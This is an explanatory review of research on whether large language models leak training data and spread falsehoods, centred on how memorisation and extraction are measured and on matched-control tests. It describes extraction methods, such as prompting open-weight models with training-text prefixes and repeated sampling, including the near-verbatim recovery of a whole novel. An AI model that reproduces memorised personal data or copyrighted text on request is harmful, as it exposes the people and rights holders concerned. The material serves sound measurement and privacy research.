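# Privacy leakage and misinformation in large language models: the evidence and how to check it

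## What the risk claims say

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text and write new text in answer to a request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Since before most people had used one, critics have claimed that these models disclose private information from the text they learned from, and that they spread falsehoods. Researchers have tested both claims in many ways, and the tests answer different questions. For instance, showing in a laboratory that a model can repeat a stranger's phone number doesn't show how often chatbot users receive one. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know roughly what a model does when it writes and what the usual terms mean.

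### How a model produces text

A model's training data is the text that a developer collects for it to learn from. For the leading models, this text comes from across the internet and includes names, addresses and opinions that people have posted about themselves or others. Software splits the text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes; 50 tokens are about 37 English words. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens that actually came next a little more probable. The weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that set the strength of the connections in the network. The trained model keeps no separate copy of its training data, so any training text it repeats comes from the weights.

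The user's input is the prompt. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a program picks one and appends it to the text, and the computation runs again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token every time, so the same prompt gives the same text. Sampling draws each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. The choice matters a good deal for leak tests. If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token training passage a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding writes out the passage on every attempt. A single sample does so with probability 0.9⁵⁰, about half a percent, though a thousand samples will almost certainly contain the passage at least once. If instead 49 of the tokens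 have a probability of 0.99 and the remaining one has 0.4, with a rival token at 0.45, greedy decoding never produces the passage, while sampling produces it about one time in four. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of this literature, reports that sampling tends to reveal more memorised text than greedy decoding. So a statement that a model "did not reproduce" a text means little without knowing how the program picked tokens and how many attempts the researchers made.

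The researchers' level of access also matters. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and read the probabilities in the formula directly. Outsiders can usually test a deployed chatbot only by sending it messages. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A test of ChatGPT therefore covers the whole system. A refusal may come from a filter even though the weights still hold the text, and a correct home address may come from a web search rather than the training data.

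### Memorisation, extraction and privacy breaches

A model has memorised a training text if its weights encode information about that specific text, so that the model gives the text an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce a memorised text in its output. A model can have memorised a text even if no one has found a prompt that extracts it. The terms are used inconsistently, which causes trouble. Xiong and colleagues define memorisation itself by what a model can reproduce, and list several narrower definitions, some of which require an exact copy and some only a close one.

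The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the same series, defines privacy as the right of a person or group to control how others access or process their sensitive information and activities. Extracting a standard software licence from a model therefore shows memorisation but breaches nobody's privacy. Privacy can also be breached without memorisation. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, sort privacy incidents into five kinds, only one of which is the leakage of training data. The others are the exposure of users' chats, the leakage of chats or retrieved documents through an AI agent's inputs and outputs, the inference of private traits from harmless-looking text, and the gathering of scattered public facts about one person. In one of their cases, public links exposed more than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok that were stored on a server, which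 did not require the model to memorise them.

### Hallucination, misinformation and disinformation

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact when nobody asked for a falsehood. Training rewards likely continuations, which are sometimes false even when every training sentence is true. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat", which may assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat".

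Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it, and disinformation is content that someone spreads in order to deceive. (Weidinger and colleagues use "misinformation" only for falsehoods without that intent, so the term may have a narrower meaning in older papers.) A court ruling that a chatbot invents for a lawyer is a hallucination and also misinformation, but not disinformation, since nobody meant to deceive. A fake news story that a propagandist requests from the same chatbot is disinformation but not a hallucination, because the model did what the user asked. The first case requires a test of accuracy, while the second requires testing whether the model complies and whether readers believe the result.

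### Four levels of claim

The claims "language models leak private data" and "language models spread misinformation" can each mean at least four things: that models do it under test, that they do it in ordinary use, that they do it at scale, or that people are harmed by it.

| Level | Privacy claim | Misinformation claim | What could show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under test | Given the start of an email from its training data, the model writes the rest, including the sender's phone number. | Asked for a false news story, the model writes one that readers believe. | Privacy: an extraction test on known training text, with the same test on similar texts the model never saw. Misinformation: an experiment that compares readers of the story with a control group. |
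| Ordinary use | People who ask everyday questions sometimes receive a stranger's details from the training data. | People who ask everyday questions sometimes receive false answers. | A sample of real conversations. Researchers trace the details to the training data, or check the answers against reliable sources. |
| At scale | Chatbots disclose the details of thousands of people a month. | AI-written falsehoods make up a large share of what people read about an election. | Privacy: a rate from a representative sample, multiplied by total use. Misinformation: a representative sample of what people see, with a reliable way to identify AI-written text. |
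| Harm | A disclosure led to fraud or stalking. | AI-written falsehoods changed how people voted. | Privacy: case records that trace the data to the model's output. Misinformation: a comparison of the behaviour of exposed and unexposed people, ideally with random assignment. |

An extraction test is weak evidence about ordinary use, because ordinary users do not type the first 50 tokens of somebody else's email. Finding no leaks in a sample of ordinary conversations doesn't rule out a large problem either. If researchers read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no leak, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate at about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of the leading systems. At one conversation each per week, a 0.3% rate would mean about two million leaks a week.

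Harm can also occur on a small scale. Bengio and colleagues list legal briefs that cite nonexistent precedents, and a fare discount for bereaved passengers that a system made up. One well-documented case is enough to establish that harm occurs, but it doesn't show how often, so it can't support a claim such as "chatbots routinely mislead the courts".

### How two papers of 2021 listed the risks

Both claims were in print before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and later authors often cite two papers for them. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, gave critics their best-known image of a language model, a parrot that strings words together by probability without understanding them. The paper discusses how big is too big, what the "possible risks" are and how one might reduce them. Among other things, it recommends that developers weigh the environmental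 and financial costs first and document their datasets carefully instead of taking in everything on the web. In ENN's *Large computer language models carry environmental social risks*, Bender described the paper as the first exhaustive review of the literature on such risks. As a review, it takes its data on leaks and falsehoods from other studies, so the original experiments are the better source for a finding. Its warnings about where ever larger models may lead are predictions.

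Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, list 21 risks in six areas and mark each one "observed" or "anticipated". The observed risks include leaking private information and giving false information. The anticipated risks include correctly inferring private traits and making disinformation cheaper and more effective.

The marks are useful, but the evidence under "observed" varies a great deal. It is fairly good for leaks. The cited evidence is an extraction experiment on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and the case of Lee Luda, a chatbot from the company ScatterLab that disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data to users. The Lee Luda case is evidence from ordinary use, which is rare in this field, but it needs careful citing for two reasons. ScatterLab had separately exposed personal information by uploading a version of the model,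 with data, to the code-sharing site GitHub, and the company was fined for collecting user data without consent.

The evidence for false information comes from tests in which GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, rated false claims as likely or named common entities when the right answer was a rare one. The risk of material harm from bad medical or legal advice is also marked "observed", but the support is thin. A group of medical practitioners asked a GPT-3 chatbot whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, and it answered that they should. This alarming answer shows what the system could output, but not what patients do with such output. The entry on leading users to unethical or illegal acts rests on GPT-3's poor scores in tests of ethical judgement, which involved no users.

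A risk classed as "anticipated" could still have some evidence behind it. For disinformation, the authors report that a student's blog post, written by GPT-3 with little or no editing, reached first place on the forum Hacker News, and few readers noticed that a model had written it. They also describe the flood of automated submissions to a US consultation on internet regulation in 2017. That was before GPT-3 existed, so it shows what bots can do to a consultation but not what language models add.

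The authors state that the short dialogues accompanying each risk are fictitious, though readers could mistake them for real exchanges. For example, the section on leaks opens with a model giving away the street address of "Alice Talbot", who is invented.

### How the International AI Safety Report words them

The *International AI Safety Report* is probably the closest thing to an official summary of the field, since more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Its first version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), states that models or systems "can 'leak' information" about people in the training data. The January 2025 version states that general-purpose AI "sometimes leaks sensitive information", whether from training or from exchanges with users. With this change, a claim about capability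 now reads like a claim about ordinary use.

The evidence in the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 changed less than the headline. The report cites academic studies in which models memorised some training data and researchers reconstructed whole examples, but it cautions that definitions of memorisation vary too much to support concrete claims about harm. It says that new risks from the use of AI in sensitive settings such as healthcare had "not materialised at scale". The same section also says that researchers had found no evidence of explicit privacy violations using general-purpose AI. That sentence appears in a paragraph on developments since May 2024 and may cover only that period. If it covers earlier years too, it is hard to reconcile with the Lee Luda case.

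Bengio and colleagues narrowed the newest edition, of February 2026, to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and a footnote lists privacy among the topics dropped since the 2025 edition. They refer readers with broader concerns to other assessments, including one by a United Nations scientific panel. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists that panel's preliminary report of 1 July 2026 in its references. The 2026 edition's table of reliability problems includes a privacy failure, but it involved an AI agent sending a user's private image to an outside tool, not a model leaking training data. The 2025 edition, not the 2026 one, is the right source for the claim that models leak their training data.

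The 2026 edition covers falsehoods much more fully, and Bengio and colleagues mostly distinguish between test results, ordinary use, scale and harm. In tests, AI-written content can change beliefs as effectively as human-written content. In ordinary use, systems still produce false information, though hallucinations have generally become less likely. They describe manipulation with AI as documented "but not yet widespread" and find limited systematic evidence that it works better than human efforts. They treat harm from unreliable answers as established, citing medical misdiagnoses, errors in legal briefs and financial losses. The evidence was all published before December 2025, so "current systems" in that text means systems about a year old.

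Other sources do not separate these levels. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue compiled from earlier lists of risks, has a single entry for the compromise of privacy by "obtaining, leaking, or correctly inferring sensitive information". *Unmitigated?* (November 2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, uses nearly the same heading and defines the risk in one sentence as systems that memorise and leak personal data or infer private information. Three of the company statements under that heading show that the evidence can be only loosely related to such a definition. Microsoft reports a test that measured inference, in which a model inferred sensitive attributes in 27% of prompts, and in 0.4% when a system message prohibited it. Apple and the surgical-robot maker Intuitive Surgical write in their annual reports that AI can raise the risk of accidental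 disclosure, a warning about possible harm of the kind that lawyers put into such filings. None of the three statements mentions training data.

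## Measuring how much training text a model can reproduce

Most published figures on memorisation come from one test, discoverable extraction. It requires a model and some text that was certainly in its training data. The steps are:

1. Take a passage of 100 tokens from the training data.
2. Give the model the first 50 tokens as a prompt.
3. Let the model write 50 more, with greedy decoding.
4. Compare these with the last 50 tokens of the passage. The passage counts as extracted if all 50 agree.
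5. Repeat with thousands of passages. The extraction rate is the share that the model completes correctly.

The test suits models that only continue a text, so researchers mostly run it on open-weight models not yet trained to chat. A match is good evidence of memorisation as long as the model could not have guessed the passage, which researchers check by running the same test on texts the model never saw. A mismatch is much weaker evidence that the model has not memorised the passage. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes an extraction procedure as ending either in a claim of memorisation or in no claim.

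### Choices that change the result

The 50-token length is a convention, and some researchers use a 32-token prompt and a 32-token continuation instead. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) tested seven sizes of Pythia, a family of open-weight models with public training data, and found that fewer passages count as memorised as the required continuation gets longer. Rates from 32-token and 50-token tests are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

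Requiring an exact match rules out near-perfect copies. If the book has "money—that" and the model writes "money— that", with an extra space, the passage fails. The alternative is to allow a few edits, usually by counting how many tokens must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the output into the original. Exact-match results can also change when the test is repeated. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, repeated the greedy test on passages that an earlier study had listed as memorised by Pythia models. Around 10–20% of the passages were not reproduced exactly. Only a small fraction of tokens differed, so the team suspects tiny numerical differences between the two computer set-ups.

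The remaining choice, between greedy decoding and sampling, turned out to matter more than the others, although early studies treated it as a detail.

### The early counts: GPT-2 and GPT-Neo

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020; usually cited as 2021, the year of the conference) made memorisation a mainstream concern. The researchers did not have GPT-2's training data, so they could not use discoverable extraction. Instead, they had GPT-2 generate 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each, some with no prompt and others from a few words of web text. They ranked the samples by signs of memorisation, such as GPT-2 assigning a text a much higher probability than a smaller model did. They picked 1,800 candidates, searched the web for each, and had OpenAI check the candidates against the training data. They found that 604 were memorised. Most were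 news, log files, licences and similar text, but some contained people's contact details.

The 604 memorised samples are 33.5% of the candidates, which measures how well the ranking worked. They are also 0.1% of all samples, but nobody inspected the other 598,200, and the authors call this figure "an extremely loose lower bound". Neither percentage is the share of the training data that GPT-2 memorised. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) later found 165,628 different memorised strings of 50 tokens in GPT-2's output. One long passage can contain many overlapping strings of that length, so comparing this count directly with the 604 would exaggerate how much more the later paper found.

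Carlini and colleagues also tested how model size and repetition affect what GPT-2 can reproduce. One training document contained a long list of Reddit links, some of them repeated many times. Given the start of a link and 10,000 attempts, the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters (weights), produced every link that occurred at least 33 times, while the smallest, with about 120 million, produced none. Carlini and colleagues stress in their abstract that each extracted text appears in just one document, but this doesn't mean that the model was trained on it only once. The random strings they list occurred between 10 and 311 times within their one document, and OpenAI trained the model on the whole dataset about 12 times, so the model processed even the rarest string about 120 times.

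Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, had the training data and could run the direct test. They used four GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, and the public dataset behind them, the Pile, which holds 825 gigabytes of books, web pages and code. (Fifty tokens are only about 25 words there, fewer than in ordinary English.) They drew roughly 500,000 passages of 50 to 500 tokens, with rare and heavily repeated passages in equal numbers, and asked for the last 50 tokens of each. They found three regularities:

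- **Model size.** A tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of passages extracted by 19 percentage points.
- **Repetition.** The share rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies. Passages with only a few copies rarely came out.
- **Prompt length.** The largest model completed 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt.

A GPT-Neo model completed 40% of the passages correctly, while a GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on a different dataset, completed about 6%, so guessing does not explain most of GPT-Neo's correct completions.

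The 33% and 65% come from a sample that deliberately over-represents repeated text, so they don't measure how much of the training data is extractable. The paper warns that the absolute level in this sample is not important. In a random sample of the Pile, the largest model completed 7% of passages even after a 950-token prompt, and GPT-2 completed 2%. From these results, the paper estimates that at least 1% of the Pile is extractable.

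The paper also converts the earlier GPT-2 result into a lower bound of 0.00000015% of GPT-2's training data, which makes its own 1% look millions of times larger. That figure seems to compare a number of passages with a number of bytes. At about four characters per token, 604 samples of 256 tokens come to as much as 0.6 megabytes, or 0.0015% of GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training data.

The same experiments on other models gave mixed results, and showed that size alone doesn't predict how much a model has memorised. Larger T5 models, which learn by filling gaps in a text, also memorised more than smaller ones, but a 3-billion-parameter T5 memorised only 3.5% of passages with 100 copies, against 53.6% for a comparable GPT-Neo. Repetition had a less regular effect. T5 memorised more of the passages with 138 to 158 copies than of those with 159 to 196, apparently because many of the former were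 mostly blank space. Meta's OPT models showed the same trends on the Pile, but even the 66-billion-parameter one memorised less of it than the smallest GPT-Neo. The cause is unclear, because Meta had both removed duplicates from OPT's training data and used a somewhat different collection.

The paper's conclusion that the decoding method made little difference has not held up. The paper compared greedy decoding only with beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the best. It left out random sampling because that method favours novel text, but most chatbots use some form of sampling.

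### From yes or no to a probability

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced the yes-or-no result with a probability. Let p be the probability that the model, given the first half of a passage, writes exactly the second half in a single try with sampling. The chance that it fails is 1 − p. If the tries are independent, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

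P(at least one success in n tries) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of producing a passage on each try (p = 0.01), the chance that it produces the passage at least once is just under 10% in 10 tries and about 95% in 299 tries (1 − 0.99²⁹⁹). Greedy decoding may never produce the same passage.

With an open-weight model, researchers can find this out in one pass instead of 299 tries. They run the known passage through the model and multiply the probabilities it assigns to the correct tokens.

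The arithmetic also shows how the greedy test can go wrong. If p is above one half, every token in the continuation must have a probability above one half, so greedy decoding always finds the passage. Below that, it can miss the passage. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters writes a passage with a probability of 16.2%. Greedy decoding gets the first 36 tokens right but misses the next one because the correct token ranks second. A user who samples would need about six tries on average to get the passage. A passage can also pass the greedy test but appear only rarely when a user samples.

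Both errors are large in practice. Of 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a collection within the Pile, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, and sampling would extract 9.04% given enough tries. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%, which confirms that larger models reproduce more text and shows that the greedy test misses more of it. But a person who makes only a few attempts will see less than the greedy rate suggests. If a passage counts only when it has at least an even chance of appearing, sampling from the smaller model takes about 17 tries per passage to match the greedy rate. The two measures can also rank models differently. Greedy decoding extracted more from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia than from a GPT-Neo model of similar size, but sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo.

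The probability of extracting a text at least once in many tries is relevant when someone wants a credit card number and can check whether it works, because they need only one success. The probability in a single try is more informative about accidental disclosure to ordinary users, but one would also need to know how often users type a prompt that produces the text.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, combined sampling with near-exact matching. A 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with at most two tokens replaced, too many to compute the probability of each. Their method therefore searches only the most probable token sequences and adds up the probabilities of the variants it finds. The sum is a lower bound on the probability of a near-exact match. The table shows their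 results for 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open-weight model.

| What counts as extracted | Exact match | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| The greedy output matches | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Sampling produces a match at least once in 1,000 tries, on average | 1.42% | 2.57% |

For the same model and passages, the loosest definition of extraction gives a rate four times as high as the strictest. On Wikipedia text written after the model was trained, the rates stayed near zero under every definition, so chance matches alone don't explain the higher rates under looser definitions. When two extraction rates for one model differ, it helps to compare the definitions before concluding that the results contradict each other.

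### Why an average misleads: the case of books

An extraction rate over random passages is a poor guide to how much of a particular text a model can reproduce. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured whole books. They moved a 100-token window through each book in steps of 10 characters, which gives about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. For each window, they computed the probability that the model would generate the second half given the first, and counted the window as extracted if this was at least 0.1%. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall in the second half of at least one extracted window.

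The current version of the paper covers 200 books and 14 open-weight models. The workshop abstract of the same title covers 13 models, so citations may give either number. The books come from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta and others used for training.

Coverage varied by book. With Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, it was about 96% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 49% for *The Alchemist*, but under 2% for most of the 200 books. Coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, was below 0.4% in every model.

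Coverage also varied by model. With a minimum probability of 1% per try, coverage of the Harry Potter book was 91% for Llama 3.1 70B, 25% for the first-generation Llama of similar size and 0.4% for the largest Pythia, though all three were trained on Books3. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was only 4% for a model from DeepSeek and 6% for one from Alibaba, both Chinese models about as large as Llama 3.1 70B.

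An average extraction rate can mislead because memorisation varies widely between books. Over random passages from Books3, the rate for Llama 3.1 70B was about 0.6%, yet the model has memorised George Orwell's *1984* practically in full. The average therefore doesn't show that memorisation of a particular book in a copyright case is negligible. It can also be too high for a typical book, since a few famous titles may account for much of it. Generalising from Harry Potter would overstate memorisation much more. The 200 books don't show what share of Books3 is heavily memorised either, because the researchers picked half of them by hand, including many popular ones.

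Even when coverage is high, a user may be unable to get the book, because the procedure feeds the model half of the text to obtain the other half and may need up to 1,000 tries for each piece. Cooper and colleagues needed much less for the first Harry Potter novel, though. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue with beam search, supplying a chapter heading whenever the model would have ended the text. The output was an almost exact copy of the novel, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They call this an extreme case, and the model was open-weight and lacked the filters of a commercial chatbot.

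### The effects of context and training time

Whether a model appears to have memorised a book can depend on the length of the prompt. Cooper and colleagues measured coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B at about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. For a novel published after the model's training, coverage was zero at every prompt length, apart from the copyright notice, so longer prompts did not make everything extractable.

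In these tests the model receives only the passage, but in many products it also receives instructions or documents from a search. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, examined how added documents affect extraction. Using 50,000 web passages from the Pile and three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they computed the probability of a 32-token continuation with the prompt alone, after a related document, and after an unrelated one. The added documents reduced the number of extractable passages overall, although some passages became extractable only when a document came first. Others remained extractable in all three conditions, and their number grew as the prompt went from 32 to 128 tokens.

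That last finding is less alarming than it sounds because the threshold was very low. In the main analysis, a passage counted as extractable if its probability was above about one in nine million (a log probability of −16). Cooper and colleagues required one in a thousand. Passages that changed status were mostly close to the threshold, so a user would typically need millions of tries to see one. The stable core matters more, because it shows that adding search results to a chatbot's input doesn't remove what the model has memorised.

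Eichin and colleagues recently studied when memorisation happens by following 64 memorised passages and 64 comparison passages through the training of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The memorised passages became easier for the model to predict than the others within the first 1,000 training steps, less than 1% of the total. By step 10,000, the model was predicting more than 80% of the memorised passages' tokens correctly, at about the time its score on a test of basic grammar first levelled off. Many of these passages did not pass the strict test until much later, because it requires 32 correct tokens in a row. Ending training a little sooner therefore seems unlikely to prevent memorisation.

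They also suggest why most memorised text is repeated text. Learning from other data kept weakening the model's memorisation of passages with more than five copies, so the model needed the further copies to restore it. This interfered little with the rarer memorised passages, which the model retained without repetition. The evidence is 32 passages of each kind per model, all from one model family, so the explanation is still a hypothesis with some support.

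### What removing duplicates achieves

Repetition in the training data is the cause of memorisation that developers can most easily reduce. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. When models trained on such data generated text without a prompt, they copied over 1% of it word for word from the training data. Models trained on the data with duplicates removed produced memorised text ten times less often and were at least as accurate.

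The gain is large because how often a model generates a text rises faster than the number of copies in its training data. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) reports a finding by Kandpal and colleagues that models generate a text that appears ten times there about 1,000 times as often as one that appears once, or about 100 times as often per copy.

Carlini and colleagues ran their 2022 test on the models from the C4 experiment and found a smaller benefit. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, removing exact duplicates cut the extraction rate from 3.6% to 1.2%, a factor of three rather than ten. Lee and colleagues had counted what the models wrote without a prompt, whereas the 2022 test prompted them with training text, which also brings out passages they rarely produce without a prompt. For passages with more than about 100 copies, removing duplicates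 did not help. Carlini and colleagues suspect that slightly altered copies had escaped the filter, which is hard to avoid in a dataset of hundreds of gigabytes.

Removing duplicates still leaves at least one copy of each text in the data. The fairly small models that Carlini and colleagues tested rarely memorised a text that occurred only once, but the researchers expected much larger models to memorise many passages that occur only a few times.

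## Telling memorised text from predictable text

A model can reproduce a training text without having memorised it. Some text is easy to guess. Given the numbers from 1 to 50, for example, any capable model will write 51. Other text is already in the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* illustrates this with a deliberately flawed test. The researchers gave a chat version of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 the first 50 tokens of a Wikipedia entry and told it to repeat them exactly. It did so for 70.1% of 3,000 entries from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 entries from after its training cutoff. The similar rates show that the model was copying from the prompt, so the 70.1% is not evidence of memorisation.

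Carlini and colleagues had noticed this loophole in their GPT-2 study and avoided it by using only short prompts. Predictable text still produced false positives, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 and repetitions of "I love you".

More serious tests have the same problem. In 2024, Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a text as memorised if a search program can find a shorter prompt that makes the model write it. The ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" passes this test with Llama 2 13B, because a 14-token prompt of near-gibberish produces the 17-token line. But so does a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. The prompt for Brunson's remark contained many of its words, including "possible scenario". Both results required a looser definition of success, so they show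 that the test can fail but not how often. Llama 2 may well have memorised Gretzky's line, but passing this test doesn't prove it.

### The matched comparison

The remedy is a control group. Earlier studies often ran their test on unseen text as an informal check, and *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* turns that check into a rule for deciding when a match counts:

1. Choose the candidates, the texts that the model may have memorised.
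2. Choose controls, texts that the model never saw. They should come from the same kind of source, have the same format and length, and be selected in the same way.
3. Score candidates and controls alike, with the same model, type of prompt and decoding method. The score is usually the probability that the model writes the text.
4. Decide how many false positives are acceptable, and set a threshold from the controls' scores accordingly.
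5. Claim memorisation only for candidates that score above the threshold.

Anything that makes seen and unseen texts equally easy to reproduce also raises the threshold. The "repeat after me" test therefore leads to no claims of memorisation, so the definition doesn't need to exclude such prompts.

Step 4 uses a conformal p-value, which depends only on how the candidate ranks among the controls. For a candidate s and N controls,

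p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

With 5,000 controls and an acceptable false-positive rate of 0.1%, a candidate passes if no more than four controls score at least as high as it does. Four such controls give a p of 5/5,001, just under 0.1%, and a fifth raises it to 6/5,001, or 0.12%. The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 99 controls, p can never fall below 1%, so no candidate could pass at 0.1%.

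An unseen text selected in the same way as the controls has at most a 0.1% chance of passing, because it is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the ranking and only the top five pass. This holds whatever the shape of the score distribution.

The guarantee is easy to over-read in several ways:

- It is not the probability that a particular claim is wrong. Someone who tests 5,000 texts, none of which the model saw, should expect about five to pass, and all five claims will be false.
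- It holds on average over all the control samples that the researchers might have drawn. For 95% of possible samples of 5,000, the threshold's true false-positive rate lies between about 0.03% and 0.2%.
- It covers false positives only, so a candidate that fails may still be memorised.

### Why short matches are weak evidence

The researchers applied the comparison to the base version of the same OLMo 2 model, whose training data is public. The candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the end of the training data in December 2023. The controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. The model had to continue each 50-token prompt with the next 10 or 50 tokens.

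| | 10-token ending | 50-token ending |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding: training passages reproduced | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| Greedy decoding: false-positive floor | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Sampling: probability a passage must exceed, at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Sampling: training passages above that probability, minus the 0.1% | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The false-positive floor is the rate at which the test flags text that the model can't have memorised. With 10-token endings, it is about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate (1.84/7.54 ≈ 24%). The comparison doesn't show which of the reproduced passages the model merely guessed, but researchers without controls would have attributed the whole 7.54% to memorisation. With 50-token endings, the floor falls to 0.04%, and even that is too high, because it comes from a single control that turned out to contain text from before the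 cutoff.

Longer endings reveal more memorisation than short ones when the false-positive rate is held at 0.1% for both, as in the lower half of the table. Ten tokens are often so predictable that a passage stands out only if the model is nearly certain of its ending. Unseen 50-token endings are so improbable that a chance of about 1 in 110,000 already suggests memorisation. Subtracting the floors gives a larger difference for short endings, 5.7 percentage points against 0.7, but the two differences come with very different false-positive rates, so they are not directly comparable.

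Controls that contain training text make the test too cautious. A few of them can hide most of the memorisation in a sample, though they don't create false claims of it. A manual check found 12 among the 5,000 controls. At the strictest level that 5,000 controls allow, 0.02%, removing those 12 raised the estimated memorisation rate from 0.44% to 3.06%.

These results support the convention of counting only matches of at least 50 tokens. Some studies count much shorter matches, down to five words in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a disputed 2026 paper. When tested on a single token, the OLMo model was correct for 65% of the training passages and 58% of the unseen ones, so a one-token match is almost no evidence of memorisation.

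But length is only a stand-in for unpredictability. A list of consecutive numbers can be longer than 50 tokens and still be easy to guess. A phone number is much shorter, but a random guess at its ten digits would be right only once in ten billion attempts, so a correct number can be good evidence of memorisation. The convention suits ordinary prose, but the controls are a better guide for other kinds of text.

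### Memorised text that nobody could extract

A claim about a single book needs a different design, because there is no population of texts to sample from. The researchers took four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 and paired each with a book the same author published after the model's training cutoff. For Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* (2003), the control was his *The Secret of Secrets* (2025). They scored every overlapping 50-token window in both books and removed control passages that reused older text. They then set the threshold at the highest remaining control score, rounded up to the next power of ten. This design does not provide a false-positive rate and shows only that none of the author's unseen prose in that one control book scored above the threshold.

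For *The Da Vinci Code* in the 70-billion-parameter model, the threshold was 10⁻²¹, which corresponds to an average probability of about 0.38 per token over 50 tokens. Nothing in the control book exceeded the threshold. By this measure, the model has memorised 68.5% of the novel, the share covered by windows above the threshold.

Very little of that would appear in an output. By the formula for repeated tries, a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ needs about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing once. At a thousand attempts a second, this would take almost seven times the age of the universe. With up to 100,000 attempts per passage, each prompted with the preceding 50 tokens, someone could extract 12.3% of the novel word for word, or 18.7% if up to five token edits are allowed. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* therefore reserves "extractable memorization" for text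 that passes the threshold and can also be produced within a realistic number of attempts.

Both percentages depend on the chosen cutoffs. Raising the threshold by a factor of 100,000 lowers the memorised share from 68.5% to 55.6%, and the limit of 100,000 attempts is only illustrative. Methods other than sampling can also extract text. A beam search that takes about as much computation as 20 samples per passage recovered 10.4% of the novel word for word, including some passages that sampling would probably not produce in 100,000 attempts.

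The method doesn't classify everything in the training data as memorised. Among the other books, the share above the threshold was 53.3% for *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% for Ta-Nehisi Coates's essay collection *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Only one window passed for Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, although the model had trained on that book too.

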